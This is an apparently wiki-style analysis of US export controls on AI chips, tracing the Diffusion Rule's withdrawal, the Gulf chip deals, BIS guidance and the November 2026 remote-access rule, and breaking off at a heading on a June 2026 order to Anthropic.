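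Small orders were the hardest part to police. Patel and colleagues thought that smugglers already dealt in small quantities and could continue under the exemption for 1,700 H100s a year, though with more of a paper trail. As evidence, the group cited Huawei's use of shell companies to buy other controlled goods. Anthropic valued one exempt order at about $40 million and asked for a lower threshold, which would have meant more licence applications for BIS to review. Microsoft and Anthropic disagreed over the quotas, but both asked the government to give Commerce more money for the work.

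BIS never had to manage an allocation that was running out or review a full year of reports, so how it would have coped is unknown.

### Where data centres and weights would go without the rule

Defenders of the rule based their case on what they expected companies to do without restrictions. In a RAND paper of January 2025, whose summary appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, Heim described the rule as a way to use computing power as leverage over how AI spreads. Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, permits are quick and governments offer subsidies, and some of those places have weak security or close business ties with China. On the podcast he added that leading AI companies would want copies of their models in such places to serve local customers, which would expose the weights to theft.

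Malaysia was the main example. Harithas reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian capacity by 2027. Goodrich described a Malaysian company, YTL, building a data centre for Nvidia chips across the street from one run by a Chinese operator. These facts show that Chinese companies were obtaining computing power abroad on a large scale while American law kept them from importing the same chips, but not that anyone broke the law.

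Glueck answered that data centres big enough to train the most advanced models use so much power that "you can see them from Mars", and that nobody could secretly divert dangerous quantities of chips from American cloud companies. He wanted the government to find out who controlled these few sites and regulate only them. This is a reasonable objection to licensing ordinary cloud services, but it doesn't address rented computing power, because a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show who its customers are. Heim acknowledged that the Diffusion Rule also dealt with renting only in part. Patel and colleagues thought BIS had deliberately left Chinese companies able to rent from American providers, because Washington could later cut off a customer that depended on them.

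The evidence for smuggling was mixed. Anthropic cited a $390 million case in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips, worth about ten exempt orders at Anthropic's own prices. It also cited a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million. At about $226 each, these cannot have been data-centre GPUs, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. As evidence of stockpiling, it cited $16 billion of Chinese orders for the H20, which was legal to sell at the time and outside the quotas. These orders show that Chinese companies buy early when they expect a ban, which supports Anthropic's plea not to delay the rule, but they are little evidence of smuggling through Tier 2.

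MERICS argued that the quotas could also discourage resale to China, because a country with a limited supply of chips would have more reason to keep them than to sell them on. The argument applies better to governments than to individual resellers, who would have earned more from each smuggled chip if the quotas had made chips scarcer.

Anthropic also warned that the United States could come to depend on foreign data centres within three to five years, as it had on China for solar panels and batteries. The comparison is loose, because American companies would have owned many of the foreign data centres. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it competes for chips and quotas on foreign buyers would have left more for American labs. SemiAnalysis was less worried about the near term. It counted more than ten gigawatt-scale campuses coming into use in the United States over two years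 and thought American companies preferred to build at home, though shortages of power and electrical equipment were pushing some projects abroad.

In April 2025 the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, proposed a narrower version of the rule (CNAS 2025). It would have kept cap-like limits for countries able to overtake the United States, specifically the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and left small quantities easy to buy everywhere. This would have lifted the caps that offended Poland and Switzerland and removed most of the paperwork. But it would have done less about Malaysia, where Chinese companies were already leasing computing capacity.

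Because the government never enforced the quotas, later events could test this warning more directly than they could test the critics' forecasts. One early sign supports it. According to AI Central, Beijing told Chinese firms to keep Nvidia purchases for their operations abroad, which would send their demand to data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The newsletter gives no figure for the chips they bought there.

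## The announced withdrawal of May 2025 and the period without enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters would have had to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding it. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS had posted an updated release by 16 May.

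BIS gave two reasons for the withdrawal. The rule "would have stifled American innovation" by burdening companies, and it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes another statement, in which BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule". Oracle, Nvidia and Microsoft had been making these objections for months. BIS did not respond to the security case for the quotas, and its release did not mention model weights.

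### The President's trip to the Gulf

Saudi Arabia committed to invest $600 billion in the United States during Donald Trump's visit on 13 May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Two days later, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to sign an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), also from 13 May, described a deal still under negotiation that would let the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips every year until 2027. A Tier 2 country's basic allocation would have covered about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, so each year's imports would have equalled between 23 and 38 basic allocations.

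Most of the chips were to go to American companies, which could have applied for universal status and avoided the allocation but would still have faced the 7% limit for any one country. If they took 400,000 B200s in the first year, equal to about 900,000 H100s, they would have needed the equivalent of about 13 million H100s between them worldwide. That might just have been possible in the first year, but they would have had to add as much again in each later year. Fortune reported that G42, the Emirati technology group that was to receive the rest, could have bought the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. The most the rule allowed any national company was 320,000.

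The administration could hardly have signed this deal and kept the quotas. But the trip did not necessarily cause the withdrawal, because the compliance date alone forced a decision that week and the companies were also lobbying against the rule. The complaint about "second-tier status" also does not apply well to the Gulf, since the rule would have made small orders easier there.

### Guidance on Huawei's chips

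BIS issued three guidance documents with the announcement. Arnold & Porter read them as a shift from allocating shipments worldwide to pressing companies, under threat of enforcement, to check their own customers more carefully.

The first, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerns advanced chips designed in China. General Prohibition 10 is a long-standing part of the EAR. It forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item that is subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. BIS applied it to Chinese chips in four steps:

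- A Chinese chip powerful enough to fall under ECCN 3A090 was probably designed with American software, or made on equipment derived from American technology, so the foreign direct product rule covers it.
- Its maker therefore needed an American licence to send the design files to the factory, and another to send the finished chips back to the designer.
- The makers probably had no such licences.
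- Anyone who uses the chip may therefore be dealing in the proceeds of a violation, unless they can show that the licences exist.

BIS wrote that it would apply this presumption to Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, and that the list was not exhaustive. The penalties include fines, imprisonment and the loss of export privileges. A company may still obtain a chip solely to test its capabilities.

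Steptoe, a law firm, noted that the EAR apply to an item no matter who holds it, so the guidance covers even companies with no American staff, owners or suppliers. In practice the threat would have been strongest against companies that also bought American chips, since they could lose their supply. The guidance partly addressed the critics' main prediction, that the quotas would push buyers to Huawei. A Malaysian cloud company that turned to Huawei because it could not get enough Nvidia chips now risked losing access to Nvidia altogether. However, BIS had not banned Ascend chips outright, and the version of the press release on its website refers only to "the risks of using" them.

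### Guidance on training for Chinese companies, and on diversion

The second document, BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), dealt with rented computing power, which the Diffusion Rule had covered only in part. BIS listed three activities that may need a licence: supplying chips to a cloud company that will train AI models for a customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, handing over chips already abroad for the same purpose, and, for Americans anywhere, providing support or services for such training.

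The licence requirement depends on "knowledge" that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company may not avoid knowledge by declining to ask. Even so, a Malaysian data centre that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not have needed a licence on this ground. The press release described the statement as covering "training and inference" (inference is the use of a finished model), but the statement deals only with training.

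BIS also warned that it could put a foreign company on the Entity List, its blacklist, for training models that might support these military uses, even if the company had broken no rule. BIS could therefore act without proving what the company knew, but only against customers it could identify.

The third document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs that a buyer may be passing chips on. They include a residential address for a large order, a company with almost no online presence, a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling for the machines, and a cloud company that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China. Another is that the customer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. This is true of nearly every AI start-up and every new data-centre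 company, so sellers could not treat it alone as grounds for suspicion.

BIS advised sellers to check when a customer was founded and who owns it, to get written confirmation from the data centre, and preferably to visit the site or hire an auditor. It wanted extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough to power roughly 5,000 B200s at about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

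None of these steps was compulsory. Under the Diffusion Rule, an outside assessor would have reported on an approved data centre every year, whereas the guidance left the seller to judge the buyer. The warning signs still had some legal force, because a seller who ignored them would find it harder to claim ignorance later.

### A rule in the regulations that nobody enforced

The announcement alone did not amend the Code of Federal Regulations, and BIS published nothing in the Federal Register in 2025 to carry out the withdrawal. The text of the Diffusion Rule, including its quotas, exceptions and control on weights, therefore stayed in the EAR until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026. In the eighteen months between the announcement and the removal, exporters had to work out what the law was from a press release.

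Baker McKenzie, another law firm, concluded that the announcement appeared to restore the controls that existed before the rule. Chips under 3A090.a would need a licence for export to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company was located. The firm thought ECCN 4E091 had "effectively been removed".

On this reading, the Portuguese cloud company in the earlier example could have ordered its 20,000 H100s, and 10,000 more, without a licence. The Indian developer could also have sold a copy of its weights to the bank in Indonesia.

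It was less clear which rules applied where the AI Diffusion Rule had loosened older controls. License Exception LPP, which was still in the regulations, would have let an Emirati university import up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Baker McKenzie thought that neither the new exceptions nor the new licence requirements still applied, so a cautious exporter would have applied for a licence anyway.

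Meanwhile, access depended on where the buyer was. Malaysian, Polish and Portuguese buyers were outside the country groups set in 2023 and needed no licence, unless they belonged to a company from China or another Tier 3 country. Saudi and Emirati buyers needed a licence for every large order, and BIS could delay or refuse it while the governments negotiated. For China, BIS moved certain chips to case-by-case review in January 2026, alongside higher American tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

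### The agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The UAE agreement was the most detailed of the new arrangements, although much of what is publicly known about it comes from press reports. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025) described a preliminary agreement on 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025, possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of them a year and American companies most of the rest. The Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed* added that parts of the US government had national security concerns about the agreement.

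The chips were to fill a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and American companies would help operate. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) lists the campus's planned capacity as 5 gigawatts, starting with 1. Combs's *UAE chip deal* (2025) reports Lennart Heim's estimate that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s. That equals five years of deliveries at 500,000 a year.

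In return, the UAE made promises about investment and security. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), it committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. This supported an existing pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The fact sheet gives no deadline for the matching data centres, and the word "finance" seems to allow the UAE to meet the commitment by lending to projects that American companies had already planned.

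The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The two governments were to strengthen checks on customers, and the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said American companies would operate the data centres. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, named OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as G42's partners and called the arrangement a global benchmark for securing American technology (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

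Like these terms, the Diffusion Rule had favoured American operators abroad, required checks on customers, and offered larger allocations in return for assurances between governments. But the rule set out its security conditions in detail in the published text, included limits that applied to every country, and did not call for investment in return.

The first announcements about Saudi Arabia came from companies. Nvidia would supply Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, with 18,000 GB300s and several hundred thousand more chips over five years, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Humain and AMD agreed to jointly invest $10 billion in data centres, and Humain and Amazon planned a $5 billion "AI Zone". Each chip shipment under these plans still required an American licence.

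### What the government licensed, and what arrived

The first licences for the UAE did not include G42. *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the chips were for American companies with data centres in the country and that G42 was to get its 20% later. It also describes the investment terms as dollar for dollar, whereas the White House compared data centres by size and power.

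The Commerce Department approved sales to G42 and Humain on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*), during the Saudi crown prince's first visit to the United States since 2018. Under the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with them. A Reuters report carried by the radio station KFGO valued 35,000 such chips at about $1 billion. Earlier that day, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered about 6% of its plan. For G42, it covered about a third of one year's share under the May agreement.

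In computing power, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. Under the Diffusion Rule, a company with national validated end user status could have held the equivalent of 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026 and 170,000 in the second. Despite the talk of a million chips, the first approvals were therefore close to what the abandoned rule would have allowed such a company at about the same time.

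The conditions are harder to compare because Commerce did not include them in its statement. Nobody outside the government and the companies could tell whether G42 had accepted stricter or looser terms than those in Supplement No. 10. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* recommended publishing the conditions so that other Gulf buyers would know what to expect.

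Deliveries were slow. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, Al Otaiba confirmed in May 2026, a year after the agreement, that the UAE had received a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips and that more were on the way. The embassy did not say how many chips had arrived. It expected the first 500 megawatts of the campus to start running in 2026, up from the 200 megawatts the ambassador had mentioned the year before.

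### A draft replacement, withdrawn after two weeks

BIS sent other agencies a draft replacement, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", in late February 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations listed it on 26 February, and reporters soon saw parts of it. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. This was also the Diffusion Rule's broadest requirement, which the Commerce Department had promised to replace with something much simpler.

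Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis, who saw a document on the plan, wrote that officials were considering special conditions for exports of 200,000 chips or more. The foreign country would have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. A second-hand summary of Reuters' reporting on the website Tech Jacks Solutions adds a lower threshold of 100,000 chips, above which governments would have had to exchange security assurances.

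The draft would therefore have made the terms of the UAE deal a general rule. It would also have been far less strict for mid-sized buyers than the Diffusion Rule. If the 200,000 chips were GB300s, a country could have bought about 15 times the old allocation before the conditions for the largest orders applied.

On 13 March the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the government website showed only that the review had ended and the department had pulled the rule. A US official told Freifeld, who broke the story for Reuters, that the rule "was always a draft and remains a draft". Freifeld called the withdrawal the latest "backpedaling" by the administration.

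Three days later the department turned to promoting exports. It invited groups of American companies to propose complete packages of chips, models and services for export under its American AI Exports Program, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The programme encourages sales but doesn't set licence requirements, which were still based on the 2023 controls.

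### Chinese companies outside China

Since the announced withdrawal, it had been unclear whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese and other Tier 3 companies still applied to the stronger chips. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into the paragraph that contained its worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could now buy an Nvidia data-centre chip without a licence. The requirement for weaker chips was not in doubt, because the rule had left it where it was.

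On 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement still applied. It reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce the rule had never covered it. BIS would enforce the requirement only when the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Legitimate data-centre operators could keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

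A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency had merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Critics saw the clarification as an admission that the rule had gone unenforced. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reported claims that Chinese companies had acquired hundreds of thousands of chips through subsidiaries outside China. It quoted the export-control analyst Chris McGuire, who blamed BIS's decision not to enforce certain controls.

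The spokesperson's account fits the legal advice of the time. Baker McKenzie had told clients in May 2025 that the requirement still applied, so a seller who took proper advice had little reason to think otherwise. But BIS would not have needed to publish an answer if nobody had acted as though the requirement did not apply, and its permission to keep using existing chips suggests that it expected some to have reached buyers who should not have had them. There is no official count of these chips. Holland & Knight (2026) described the guidance as coming "at a time of uncertainty" over these exports.

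McGuire pointed out that the guidance left unclear whether BIS was enforcing the extra checks it requires of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, on orders for AI chips. The guidance also did not extend to rentals. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy a server, but it could still rent the same server from a Malaysian company unless the provider had reason to expect a military use.

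### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule, tells officials not to enforce it, and issues three guidance documents. Saudi Arabia commits to invest $600 billion in the United States |
| 15 May 2025 | Exporters would have had to start complying. The United States and the UAE sign their AI agreement and unveil the 5-gigawatt campus |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent each for G42 and Humain |
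| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves certain chips for China to case-by-case review |
| 26 February 2026 | The government lists a draft replacement rule as under review |
| 13 March 2026 | The Commerce Department withdraws the draft |
| 16 March 2026 | The department invites proposals for its American AI Exports Program |
| May 2026 | The Emirati ambassador confirms the delivery of a first batch of Nvidia chips |
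| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms the licence requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operate |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS removes the Diffusion Rule from the regulations |

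## The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations on 19 November 2026, in an interim final rule that dealt mainly with rented computing power. Since 2023, Chinese companies had needed an American licence to buy Nvidia data-centre chips in Malaysia, but BIS had not clearly stopped them from renting the chips there. The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for data centres abroad that give Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

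The rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS set 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. Sellers had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way. Following an executive order, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", so an "SI semiconductor" is an AI chip.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

BIS described the repeal as a formality. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it removed:

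- the licence requirement for advanced chips going to any country in the world;
- ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights, together with § 734.9(l), the foreign direct product rule for weights trained abroad;
- License Exception AIA, for buyers in allied countries, and License Exception LPP, for small orders;
- the validated end user programme for data centres.

The country tiers disappeared with them, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. BIS seems to have abolished the validated end user programme rather than restore its October 2024 version.

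For most of the world, the repeal wrote existing practice into law. The Portuguese cloud company still needs no licence for its 20,000 H100s, as long as it doesn't rent too many of them to Chinese customers. The repeal also settled the doubt about License Exception LPP, so a Saudi university can no longer argue that the exception covers its small orders.

BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One is License Exception ACM, which lets factories and warehouses handle chips without a licence for each movement. Server makers in Malaysia have more use for it than before November, because chips going to Malaysia need a licence again.

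The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips. If BIS had returned to the narrower 2023 version, a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Brazil could have fallen outside American law, and the new controls would not have applied to it.

### Data centres with Chinese customers

The new control is in § 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to any foreign data centre that gives companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case.

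The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s, a figure it credits to TechCrunch. That equals about 330 of the newer B200s or 200 of the newer GB300s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low and says that the Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice that amount as a small order.

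The threshold is also far below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. At their peak 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS said it wanted to prevent advanced models from being run as well as trained, which partly explains the low figure.

TPP measures the speed of the chips, not the amount of computing they do. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for a year stays under it and gets about 250 times as much computing. BIS's explanation doesn't make clear whether a data centre must count its Chinese customers together, because it refers to access for "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. WilmerHale's description suggests that it must. On that reading, ten Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each from one data centre would trigger the requirement.

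BIS adds up a customer's chips across "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share work and data as a single system, so operators cannot avoid the count by dividing the chips among them. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, though it would struggle to train one large model on them.

The control also covers intermediaries between the data centre and the Chinese company. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's explanation that a supplier needs a licence if it has reason to know that a customer from elsewhere is training models for a D:5 company, helping to train them, or "providing SI models" to one. A Singaporean start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a Chinese bank would count, even if nobody at the bank logged in to the machines.

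BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. The system must also be "exclusively used" for recommendations, so a cluster also used for other work would probably not qualify. ByteDance could presumably go on renting chips in Malaysia to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to run a chatbot above the threshold. It expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, enough for some 300,000 B200s, or roughly 900 times the threshold.

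### Checks on customers, and chips already abroad

A supplier must ask how the data centre checks its customers, and whether anyone from a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls those customers. A refusal or an inadequate answer is a red flag, and unless the supplier resolves it, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Suppliers must also keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). When they ship without a licence, they must warn the recipient that switching to the restricted use later will require BIS's permission.

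BIS treats that switch as a "transfer (in-country)", although the chips stay where they are. Suppose a Japanese data centre buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and two years later signs a contract to rent 2,000 of them to a Chinese developer. The data centre then needs a licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had nothing to do with the original export. BIS also blocked use of the EAR's *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts.

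Data centres that served such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that BIS left it unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and that many contracts do not entitle operators to the customer information they now need.

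American cloud companies face the same requirement for their data centres abroad. The control applies to exports, reexports and transfers inside a foreign country, so it does not seem to cover chips that never left the United States. For example, a Chinese company could apparently still rent 1,000 H100s located in Texas.

### Licences for five countries

The five countries need licences because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a sharply critical commentary, describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. According to the commentary, much of the rise came from data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and some probably came from smuggling.

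This requirement depends only on the destination, so a Malaysian university that wants 50 H100s for medical research needs a licence. Even the Diffusion Rule would have exempted an order of that size.

Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without the 7% limit that the Diffusion Rule would have imposed. A Japanese, German or Malaysian cloud company that wants to build there needs a licence. Critics had complained that the Diffusion Rule favoured the large American cloud companies, and the new rule favours them more in these five countries.

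Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, a lower status under the EAR, and blacklisting of the companies involved. The Diffusion Rule had offered governments a doubled allocation in return for security assurances, but the November rule contains no comparable offer.

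### Whether the UAE has its own requirement

Holland & Knight lists a sixth destination, the UAE, as subject to a new licence requirement with an exception for pre-approved entities. BIS's summary lists only five countries, as do Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale.

A separate licence requirement for exports of advanced chips to the UAE predates the November rule. It began in 2023 because the country was in Group D:4. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE to Group A:5, a list of close partners, which would otherwise have ended the requirement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, BIS kept it for all except a list of approved entities. The approved entities are Emirati government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, and, for 270 days, G42 and Core42.

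The exception Holland & Knight describes matches the July one, so the firm probably mistook a requirement BIS had carried over for a new one. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* says the approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Until then, G42 can buy advanced chips without a licence for use in the UAE, but a similar Malaysian company cannot do so for use in Malaysia.

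### Chip designers and factories

BIS also tightened the checks it requires of chip factories. Under the due-diligence rule issued days after the Diffusion Rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a data-centre AI chip under 3A090.a. The factory can overcome this presumption in certain ways, for instance if BIS has approved the chip's designer. The November rule allows fewer of these ways when the designer is from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

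Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption in Israel, whose designers can no longer qualify as "authorized" and must rely on "approved" status they already hold. The change also suggests that BIS was still enforcing the checks at TSMC, which was unclear after its May 2026 guidance, since it would make little sense to tighten a presumption that factories were free to ignore.

### The two rules side by side

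| | Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Exporters of data-centre chips to any country, with exceptions for allied buyers, small orders and approved companies | Exporters to D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries (except close partners), the five added countries and unlisted buyers in the UAE; exporters to companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever they are; suppliers and operators of data centres abroad that give such companies access above the threshold |
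| What BIS counts | Chip power in place in a Tier 2 country, or held by an approved company | Chip power that companies from D:5 or Macau can use at one data centre or a linked group |
| Limit | 790 million TPP per Tier 2 country for 2025–2027, then refusal | 12 million TPP, then case-by-case review; no country quotas |
| What the buyer must promise or show | Allied buyers: not to pass chips outside Tier 1 or rent them for certain training. Approved companies: security, staff vetting, supply-chain limits and regular reports | Data centres: information on how they check customers, and a licence before any switch to the restricted use |
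| Model weights | Licence for closed weights trained with 10^26 operations or more; published weights free | No classification for weights; supplying models to a D:5 company can bring a data centre's customer within the control |

The 2025 rule tried to limit how much computing power most countries could accumulate, regardless of who used it. In 2026 BIS set no limit on a country's total and instead based its controls on who uses the chips. Poland and Switzerland, which had resented being placed in Tier 2, can now buy as many chips as they like.

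The security conditions ended along with the validated end user programme, and BIS relies instead on suppliers to ask about a data centre's customers. Suppliers will have to depend on the operator to tell them who rents the machines, and the operator may lose a large contract by answering honestly.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

For years BIS told cloud companies that renting out computing power was outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to guidance quoted by WilmerHale. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let it restrict access to chips through the cloud. Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale takes BIS's support for the bill as a sign that the agency thought it needed Congress to grant this power. That is some evidence, but agencies also ask Congress to confirm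 powers that they expect someone to challenge.

BIS worded the new control as a condition on hardware. For a new shipment this is fairly ordinary, because the EAR already made some licences depend on what the buyer would do with an item. The claim that a data centre "transfers" chips when it signs a new customer is harder to defend. The 90-day requirement is the hardest to defend, because a data centre that has been renting to a Chinese company since 2024 has neither shipped anything nor changed its use of the chips. WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition in the EAR these licences would lift.

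A court might agree with the critics on that point without changing much in practice, because BIS undoubtedly controls future shipments and most operators will want newer chips.

The 2023 controls required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS now also maintains that this phrase always covered chips in a third country if such a company was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advised companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

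If a Japanese data centre with 10,000 H100s was built to rent 6,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS holds that the supplier already needed a licence in 2023. If the company rents 2,000 instead, the licence requirement starts in November 2026. If it rents 500, the new control does not apply.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* mocked the idea that a ban nobody had noticed had been in place for three years, and Morrison Foerster called BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable". BIS's May 2025 guidance supports these criticisms, because it tied the licence requirement for such training to knowledge of a military-intelligence or weapons use. If BIS had thought that the supplier needed a licence anyway, that condition would have been pointless for any data centre that served mainly Chinese customers. However, the 2023 wording is broad, and "for an entity" can naturally include a data centre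 built for a single tenant.

### First reactions

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on the day BIS filed it. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he praised BIS for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" and said that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". However, BIS had been reviewing applications to sell H200s to China case by case since January, and it will review applications under the new control in the same way.

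The government was apparently divided over whether to issue the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to credit its own regulation to others, and WilmerHale took the phrase as evidence of the split.

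Most of the other early commentary came from law firms, which advise clients and so have an interest in stressing how much has changed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the rule the largest expansion of controls on advanced computing under the Trump administration. Morrison Foerster encouraged companies to use the comment period to challenge the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites.

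The exemption for American companies may also change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the President had recently spoken of restricting data centres that American companies run abroad, though it was unclear what policy, if any, would follow.

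## Export control of AI models after the rule

BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, the control on closed model weights, in the 22 months before it removed the classification in November 2026. But on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the government lifted the order 18 days later.

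### The letter of 12 June 2026

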